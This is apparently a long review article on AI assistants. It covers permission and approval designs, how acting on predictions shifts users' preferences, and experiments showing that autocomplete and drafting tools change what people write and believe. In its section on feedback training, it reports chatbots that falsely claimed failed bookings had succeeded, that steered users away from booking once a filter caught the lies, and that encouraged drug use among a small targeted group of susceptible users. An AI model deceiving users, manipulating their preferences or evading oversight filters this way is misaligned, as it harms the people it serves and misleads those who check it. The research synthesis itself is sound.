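Before the task, participants had also said how an assistant should handle two examples from each category. The rules group was later asked about 56 extra actions where their answer to the matching example had been "never", and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons, since a particular purchase can look better than purchases in general, or they may have given in to a well-timed request. A "never" rule would have been safer for someone who wanted a firm limit.

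Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company that judged its permission settings by asking users whether they felt in control would find nothing wrong with any of these designs.

Even a firm rule works only if the system can tell which actions the rule covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions, and tested it on 120 tools that people had labelled, many of them ambiguous. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The experiment avoided this problem because Yan had sorted its 18 actions by hand.

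### Too many questions or too much permission

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as requests accumulate. OpenAI has seen signs of it in Codex, where users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. OpenAI attributes this to a lack of expertise, fatigue or both. People can also avoid these requests by giving broad permission. Among the internal users OpenAI observed, a sizable minority allowed every command that begins with "python". This is close to unlimited permission, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

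Fatigue doesn't explain Yan's result. The people who answered the most questions, 18 each, approved the smallest share of the extra actions, while the rules group answered about 11 and approved the largest share. But 18 questions in one session are probably too few to tire anyone. Those participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, answering for an agent that took 200 actions a day would take 26 minutes, and most people would presumably start to answer faster.

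The rules group spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for those who decided on every action themselves, but the difference could be due to chance. Judging by Yan's totals, about 30 of the 129 seconds went on setting the rules. On a second, similar day, with the rules already set, the rules group would spend about 45 seconds less than the other group, or nearly a third less.

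A screening model can reduce the number of questions further if it passes on only doubtful actions. In the experiment, it referred every action that went beyond the task and only three that didn't. Participants then approved 46% of the extra actions. Better detection alone wouldn't have changed this, because they had been shown every one. The scripted actions were probably easier to classify than real ones, and Yan notes that in another test, automated reviewers missed some cases when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

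If the model had blocked these actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all seven, but participants would have lost the call to the airport, which nearly everyone wanted, and three actions that their task required. It is probably better to ask less often and make each question more informative. Someone who reads "Buy a $25 lounge pass?" may think about whether a lounge would be pleasant. Adding "You didn't ask for this" would draw their attention to the permission they are about to give. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally, so the experiment didn't measure how much this addition would help.

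Yan suggests that an assistant could also use repeated answers to propose narrower rules. If someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the assistant could offer a rule for that colleague and keep asking about everyone else. The user has to confirm the rule, so the assistant isn't treating past approvals as permission for future messages. But if the user approved those messages out of fatigue, the rule would make a careless habit permanent. It would help if the assistant showed the user a few of the messages the rule would have let through.

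For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user doesn't have to answer, but the assistant takes silence as consent, so this is fair only if the user is likely to see the countdown.

### Is reading harmless?

A read-only limit prevents many of the worst mistakes. A dot that can only read can't buy a non-refundable room, delete a mailbox, or transfer money if a malicious email contains hidden instructions to do so.

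However, the people in Yan's experiment who judged every action didn't treat reading as harmless. Only 12 of the 34 let the assistant read their bank transactions, and 12 let it read their private messages, the same number that let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The group was small, and the accounts were imaginary.

They had reason to be wary. Once private information appears in a suggestion on a shared screen, the user can't undo the disclosure the way they could cancel a refundable hotel room. Research can also disclose information, even when the assistant changes nothing, because comparing rooms in Lisbon means entering the traveller's dates and destination on hotel sites. And an inbox contains messages from people who haven't agreed to let a dot read them, such as a letter from the traveller's sister about her divorce.

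The read-only limit also doesn't distinguish reading that the person wanted from reading they didn't. In Yan's experiment, one required action was to search the inbox for trip confirmations, and one extra action was to read private messages. A read-only limit would permit both, although participants had asked for the trip confirmations and had given no reason to open the private messages.

A permission that names a purpose comes closer to what people want. "You may search my mail for travel bookings" covers the flight confirmation but not the letter from the user's sister. Such a permission is harder to enforce than a read-only limit, because the assistant may have to scan the whole inbox to find the bookings. The permission therefore has to limit what the assistant keeps and uses as well as what it opens. An assistant that came across the sister's letter while looking for a flight could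 discard it, and not mention the divorce when it later suggested asking her for the spare room.

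## How acting on a prediction can change the preference

An assistant that books a traveller's hotels also influences what the traveller gets used to, so it can change what the traveller wants even if it has permission for every booking and predicts each choice correctly. The new preference then looks like evidence that the predictions were right.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A traveller would pick a chain hotel over a guesthouse on 55% of trips. The assistant predicts a chain hotel every time and books one. Each stay closes a tenth of the gap between the traveller's current probability of picking a chain and certainty, perhaps because they collect loyalty points and forget how to find a good guesthouse. After n stays, the probability is

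1 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten stays, the assistant's prediction would be right about 84% of the time if the traveller chose freely, up from 55%, even though the assistant has learned nothing and its prediction hasn't changed.

An assistant that began with the wrong guess would look almost as good. If it booked guesthouses, the traveller would lean slightly towards guesthouses after a single stay. This table shows how often each assistant's prediction would match a free choice:

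| Stays so far | Always books chain hotels | Always books guesthouses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 84% | 81% |
| 20 | 95% | 93% |

Real preferences won't follow such a neat rule, and repetition can also bore people. But the general effect is well known. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. This happens most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain, as this traveller's was.

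The records can mislead even if the traveller's preferences don't change. If the assistant books ten chain hotels and counts them as the traveller's choices, the history will show that the traveller chose a chain hotel every time. Conversation creates similar problems. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes someone who is worried about keeping their job and is using a chatbot while writing a report. The person refuses a suggestion but continues the conversation, and the chatbot takes this as a sign that they would rather finish the report before resting, when they may just not have stopped yet.

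Tests of personalisation can miss the effects of an assistant's actions on a person's preferences. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scripts changes in its simulated users' preferences before the conversations begin, so that the researchers know the right answer. An assistant can do well by noticing these changes, but the test doesn't measure any changes that the assistant causes.

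### Side effects and learned influence

The hotel assistant follows a fixed rule, so the change in the traveller is a side effect. A system learns to influence people when training makes a behaviour more common because that behaviour changes people in ways that raise the system's score. The system doesn't need to intend this.

Ordinary use of a chatbot may have side effects of this kind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some people the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations, for others it had a summary of their survey answers, and for the rest it had no information about them. In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew about equally fast with and without personalisation.

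Both the people whose chatbot had a memory and those whose chatbot knew nothing about them also ended the week less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice. Nothing in the study rewarded the chatbot for this. However, every participant used a chatbot, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions day after day.

Learned influence is harder to remove than influence that is a side effect of a rule. A designer who finds the side effect can change the rule, but if training rewards influence, blocking one tactic may lead the system to learn another.

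### Why looking further ahead can reward influence

Suppose a company trains an assistant to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. A traveller who is happy with any large chain hotel is easier to satisfy than one who wants somewhere different each time. If the training counts only the next trip, the assistant does best by finding something the traveller likes now, but if it counts acceptances over several years, the assistant may do better by first making the traveller less particular.

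Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a simple example. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them loses 100 over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. More generally, if influencing someone loses C at first and then gains g at every later step, it raises the total score over H steps when

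(H − 1) × g > C

If changing a person brings the system a continuing gain, the change becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for simple cases in which the person changes permanently. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon changes the person.

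A longer horizon also gives the system time to influence people in ways that take many steps. But a short horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

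### An early attempt to penalise influence

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to predict, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and to train it to avoid those changes. They used simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

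The simulated users chose items by a version of the noisy-choice formula. Their preferences shifted towards ones they expected the recommender to satisfy, though they also gave some weight to their current preferences. The researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. They then trained a model on 7,500 records of users' choices, each ten steps long, to forecast how preferences would change under a new recommender, and kept another 2,500 records to test it.

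The penalty scored each recommended item on three measures: how much the user valued it at the time, how much they would have valued it with their initial preferences, and how much they would have valued it if they had been getting random recommendations instead. A recommender whose items appealed to users only because it had changed their preferences would score badly on the last two.

| Recommender | Value to the user at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
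|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but its users would originally have considered its choices worthless. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but a company might not accept it. The gains in the other two columns are also less surprising than they look, because the researchers trained the recommender to raise those scores.

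The results were similar when the researchers trained recommenders on the forecasting model instead of the simulated users. The three scores totalled 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the forecasting model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company using this method would have correctly picked the penalised recommender but underestimated the harm the other would do. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so we can't infer from it how often recommenders would benefit from manipulating real people.

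### What language models learn from a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots learn to influence their users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The training made replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

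In one setting, the chatbot was helping someone book travel, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. It also sometimes tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This second tactic is preference shaping. If it works, the user no longer wants the trip and so won't mind that the booking failed.

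Williams and colleagues then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers arranged for only 2% of these users to reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could identify them from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on it, though the researchers report that the targeting didn't rely on those particular clues.

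This chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Tests that report an average will easily miss harm to one user in fifty. Adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but they involved no real people. Some of the behaviour exploited desires the users already had, such as a desire for drugs, and didn't create new ones. The experiments also don't settle whether longer training horizons increase the harmful behaviour. It appeared with a horizon of only one or two turns. Extending the horizon to up to ten turns didn't noticeably increase it, but Williams and colleagues found training at that length too unstable to draw conclusions.

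Later evidence suggests that the incentive also exists outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

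In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations that showed this kind of regret were rated worse than average. An early thumbs-up can therefore reward advice the person later regrets taking.

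Training doesn't necessarily strengthen this incentive. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest made harmful ones neither much more nor much less common, so the scores neither reflected users' apparent liking for such replies nor corrected for it. The study looked at conversations one at a time and couldn't follow people afterwards, so it is better evidence about what people approve of than about lasting changes in what they want.

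Measuring manipulation properly would require looking at both the system and the person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from whether people's beliefs and decisions change. A clumsy manipulation attempt may have no effect, while a helpful assistant can change someone's preferences without such tactics. Even [suggested wording](#) can shift the opinions people express.

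### The earlier self or the later one

If an assistant changes what someone wants, it is unclear which preferences the assistant should serve. In an example from Carroll and colleagues (2024), Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Ordering the food would respect her present choice but defeat the purpose of her earlier request.

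The example gets harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Suppose it was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with her diet and approves of how the assistant treated her, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count, and find a weakness in each:

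| Whose evaluation counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can reward making them easier to please later |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if they finally approve of it |
| The person at the start | It can lock in old wants and make the later person miserable |
| The person they would have become without the AI | It rules out improving on that course and can still reward unwanted influence |
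| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | There may be almost nothing left for the AI to do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, none worse off than with no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |

If a system judges the outcome by a person's earlier preferences, it gains nothing by changing their later ones, but it can still do harm. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will hate it once he has started.

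The last and most cautious option in the table allows influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, the system must do nothing, because the original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that this rule will often be too restrictive to be useful.

They doubt that any formula can settle the matter, but point out that people manage without one when they help friends who change. In Alice's case, the reason she changed her mind seems important. If her doctor has told her that she can relax her diet, her new request is good evidence of what she would endorse. If the assistant has spent months playing down her worries, the request is weaker evidence, because the assistant helped to produce it.

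It is still her decision. The assistant could remind her of the earlier rule, ask whether she wants to drop it and then do as she says. She could also have strengthened the rule from the start by requiring a day's delay before any change took effect. That would protect her from a passing craving without letting the assistant overrule her indefinitely.

### A budget for influence

Another approach is to leave open which self is right and limit how far the assistant may move the person. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of several constraints on AI systems. They compare what the person comes to want under the assistant with what they would come to want under some baseline:

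Δ(t) = d(E[θ(t) | π], E[θ(t) | π₀])

ΣΔ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

θ(t) represents the person's preferences at time t, π is the assistant's way of behaving, and π₀ is the baseline behaviour. E averages over possible outcomes, and the gap Δ(t) is the distance d between the average preferences under π and under π₀. B is the largest sum of gaps allowed over the whole period, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

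In the hotel illustration, suppose the baseline is a traveller whose probability of picking a chain stays at 0.55. After ten chain bookings, the probability is 0.29 above the baseline, and the gaps after each booking add up to about 1.86. If the limit δ is 0.1, the assistant can book two chain hotels in a row, but a third would exceed it. The assistant would then have to book a guesthouse or find some other way to bring the preference back towards the baseline.

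The formula is flawed because it averages preferences before comparing them. Suppose an assistant lets the traveller choose once and then books the same type of hotel on every later trip. The traveller has a 55% chance of choosing a chain and a 45% chance of choosing a guesthouse. After ten bookings, the traveller will strongly favour whichever type it was. But averaged over both outcomes, the probability of picking a chain is still 55%, so the formula gives an influence of zero. Measuring the gap for each outcome before averaging would fix this.

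Kanwal and Tran also want δ to limit how fast preferences change. As written, δ limits how far preferences can be from the baseline, so the whole permitted change could happen in one step.

### Compared with what?

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. If the baseline stays at 0.55, every change in the traveller's preference counts as suspect, although people also change without AI. Carroll and colleagues (2022) used random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, but these influence people too. In the hotel illustration, random bookings would lower the average probability of picking a chain from 0.55 to about 0.52 after ten stays.

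Letting travellers book for themselves seems more natural. If each stay they choose has the same effect as one the assistant chooses, the average remains at 0.55, but individual travellers typically drift about 15 percentage points either way after ten trips. The assistant can't know which way a particular traveller would have drifted, so it can't calculate exactly how much it has changed them.

Better data on how people's preferences normally change would help. *HorizonBench* (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about their everyday preferences and events in their lives, and used the results to make its simulated users more realistic. In the simulation, each life event has a 15% chance of changing a small group of related preferences. Such data can suggest how much change to expect in a population, but they can't show what one person would have wanted without an assistant.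 They will also be harder to collect once most people have an assistant.

Even a perfect forecast of life without the assistant might be the wrong standard. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline works badly when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence. For an educational assistant, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. The equivalent for hotels might be a good travel agent, who would also influence the traveller but would probably mention a guesthouse now and then. Choosing a tutor or travel agent as the baseline requires deciding what good influence looks like, a decision the budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

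Some influence is welcome. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that changing people may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Someone who asks an assistant to help them enjoy running would be disappointed if it stopped helping as soon as they began to enjoy it. Under a strict budget on influence, this success would count against the assistant in the same way as making someone dependent on gambling.

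### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system can't tell welcome changes to a person's preferences from unwelcome ones without knowing the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on so many dishes. An assistant that only predicted what this person would choose would never suggest mushrooms, and the dislike would probably last.

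People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The traveller might like to become more adventurous and be happy for the assistant to suggest a guesthouse sometimes, but object if it hid the chain hotels, even if both methods led to the same new taste.

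Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask whether they accept that, much as ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This would be hard to do well because the system would need to forecast the change, and the best evidence here that it could comes from simulated users. A single hotel booking changes very little, so a warning before each one would be tiresome and the traveller would have no reason to refuse. It makes more sense to ask about the pattern: "Your last ten stays were in chain hotels. Should I include guesthouses next time?"

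A system that needs permission to change someone's preferences may learn to change their meta-preferences first. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say nobody knows how easy it would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But months of reassurance from an assistant, as in Alice's case, could plausibly change both kinds of preference. An assistant that learns from which suggestions people accept would have an incentive to phrase its questions in whatever way gets the most agreement.

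Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone may vaguely wish they liked opera but love the musicals they watch, and an assistant that kept recommending opera would annoy them. When asked how they want to change, people may also describe the person they feel they ought to be. They often describe even their ordinary preferences inaccurately, so these answers deserve some caution too.

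Asking early would help, before the assistant has had much chance to influence the answer. During set-up, the traveller could say which habits they want to keep, which they want to change and what kinds of encouragement they would accept. The assistant could save those answers and show them again a year later, next to what it now predicts the traveller wants and a list of what it suggested or booked in between. The traveller could then decide whether the difference is a change they welcome.

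## What text suggestions do to writing and opinions

Most experiments on how AI systems can change what people want used simulated users, but autocomplete lets researchers study real ones. An email program or phone keyboard predicts what someone is about to write and offers it as a suggestion. Researchers can randomly choose who sees the suggestions, record every keystroke and compare what people write with and without them. Autocomplete is also a mild form of proactive help, since a writer can dismiss a suggestion by continuing to type. If it still changes what people say or think, designers can't assume that a suggestion is harmless just because it is easy to ignore.

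### The predictable word

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to each caption 12 photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed them only when the system was confident for another four, and showed none for the rest. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even when suggestions were hidden. This let them compare captions from all three keyboards.

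Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system hadn't predicted. People tended to write "man", for example, where they might otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". In a doctoral thesis, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did. Positively biased phrases also led people to write more positively.

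Some of a predictive keyboard's accuracy may come from its own influence, as in the example of the traveller and the chain hotels. If it suggests "man" and the writer accepts, the prediction looks correct even if the writer would otherwise have chosen another word. This influence matters little in a caption, but more when the suggestion expresses an opinion.

### A post about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on whether autocomplete affects opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences in reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, when they paused typing for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions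 made the model favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half.

Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People who used the favourable model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people who used the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

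The researchers later asked everyone whether social media is good for society overall. Of those who had written unaided, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable model. The critical model shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations, while the opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5. An assistant that inferred people's views from text it had helped them write would therefore overestimate how much their views had changed.

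Few people noticed the bias. When the model's suggestions favored their side, 10% said the suggestions weren't reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% when the suggestions favored the other side. Most also didn't think the model had affected their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the writing task, in case this committed them to a position. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between groups, but the experiment can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

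### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. They preregistered both, recording their plans in advance, and published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes one experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others got suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

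On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "not sure", people who wrote with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. That is nearly half the distance from being unsure to leaning one way. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view", and the AI suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards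 the suggested position, unlike people who wrote unaided.

This is stronger evidence than the social media experiment because the researchers knew what people had thought beforehand. Many people probably also had firmer views on these topics. Even so, about three quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

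Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words. These people selected themselves by rejecting the suggestions, so this result is less certain than the overall one. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a low acceptance rate as proof that suggestions have no effect.

### Reading instead of thinking

The suggestions might have changed opinions by giving people new arguments. This probably explains some of the shift, but the group that read the same arguments in a list moved less. Jakesch and colleagues also found that posts leaned towards the model's side from the first sentence, whereas they would have expected good arguments to persuade people gradually. The comparison with the list is imperfect because people read it once, before they began, while autocomplete showed them arguments repeatedly, just as they paused to think. Either difference could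 matter, apart from any effect of writing the words oneself.

Another possible explanation is that people accept suggestions to save effort. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model shifted the opinions in a post by 0.38 among people who wrote it in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste seems to increase the effect on what people write, though hasty writers may differ in other ways. Saving effort is a poor explanation for the change in people's own opinions, because agreeing with the AI doesn't make a survey question easier to answer.

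People may also have persuaded themselves by writing the words. They could have inferred their opinion from what they had just written, or adjusted it to avoid feeling inconsistent. Or the arguments they had used could have come to mind more easily when they answered the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to tell these mechanisms apart. The simplest version, in which people are persuaded by accepting the AI's words, doesn't easily account for the people who accepted nothing, though they could still have put the AI's ideas into their own words.

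The best evidence comes from *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), in which 19 people wrote about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then watched replays of their sessions and described what they had been thinking. Many had begun judging the AI's ideas instead of developing their own. One complained, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes argued against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

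Bhat and colleagues found similar patterns in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 social media experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. When the researchers simulated the same assistant for people who had written unaided, suggestions appeared for only 72 seconds. The difference suggests people spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

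Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that someone's post mentioned it 3.97 times as high. For example, if one post in ten would otherwise have mentioned cyberbullying, about three in ten would mention it after a suggestion. The odds that the topic appeared in text people had written themselves were still 1.65 times as high.

Influence explains only part of this, because autocomplete continues what someone has already written. A person writing about cyberbullying will see more suggestions about it. But people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the suggestions must have caused at least some of that difference.

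The attention explanation is therefore well supported for what people write about, but less certain for how their opinions change. It seems likely that a suggestion draws someone's attention to an idea, and that they find it more convincing after adding their own reasons and examples. This would explain why even people who accept none of the suggestions can change their minds, but none of these experiments tested the whole sequence.

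### Pizza, sushi and Christmas

Suggestions can also push writing in one direction even when nobody has told the model to take a side. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking a manager for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, and others got short suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture.

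The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. People's choices changed little. About 14% of the Indian writers with suggestions chose Christmas, compared with 12.5% of those without, a difference too small to be meaningful in groups of 36 and 24. The suggestions had more effect on how people wrote. Indian writers who described Diwali without suggestions often mentioned worship and the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write in general terms about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

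The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify a writer's country from an essay. It was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of those written with suggestions. For the leave emails alone, which barely mention culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing more than the reverse. The suggestions corrected few grammatical mistakes in the Indian essays, so better grammar doesn't explain the change.

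An assistant could easily miss this loss. The Indian writers accepted a larger share of suggestions than the Americans, 25% against 19%, and suggested text made up about half of their essays. Yet they edited accepted suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, and each accepted suggestion sped up their writing less. A company that judged its assistant's fit by acceptance rates would conclude that it suited the Indian writers better.

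### Drafts that people approve

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied AI that writes whole paragraphs, which is closer to what an assistant does when it drafts a message. In the main experiment, 1,501 adults in the UK rated their agreement with three political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The researchers asked people to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and to choose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

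People edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of these, they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own version, so they weren't choosing the AI's to avoid the work.

About 10,000 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer than paragraphs the same writers wrote without AI, and they judged the writers to be 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme. The writers welcomed seeming clearer but generally didn't want to seem more extreme, so the drafts they approved conflicted with what they said they wanted. Approving a draft therefore didn't show that they would endorse the impression it gave.

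Röttger and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted change without losing the welcome ones. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help, but a more elaborate method did. The assistant wrote several drafts, and two other models, trained on readers' ratings, picked the one whose position they predicted would seem closest to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but people preferred the AI's version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected drafts also added less clarity and confidence. A company that trains its assistant on which drafts people accept will have little reason to use the more faithful method.

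AI help doesn't always make opinions sound stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot as they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. This may be compatible with the earlier result, since a model given a position might state it more forcefully, while one that has to supply the position might avoid taking sides. But only 27 people used the chatbot heavily, and they chose to do so, so some of them may have had no strong view to begin with.

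A model can change a text's meaning even when asked to correct its grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. After a grammar edit, the essay said that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, yet still concluded that America wasn't ready.

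### Why warnings didn't help

In the experiment on four political topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers had expected the advance warning to work because people mostly hadn't noticed the bias, and because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

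The difference may be that misinformation is false, and someone who knows that a claim may be false can check or discount it. An assistant can be biased even when every point it makes is true and reasonable, because the bias lies in which points it offers and leaves out. A warning doesn't supply the missing points, and the writer who found that the critical suggestions "weren't wrong" would have had no reason to reject any particular one. An explanation given afterwards also comes too late to affect what the person has already thought about and written. These reasons fit the interviews, but no experiment has tested them directly.

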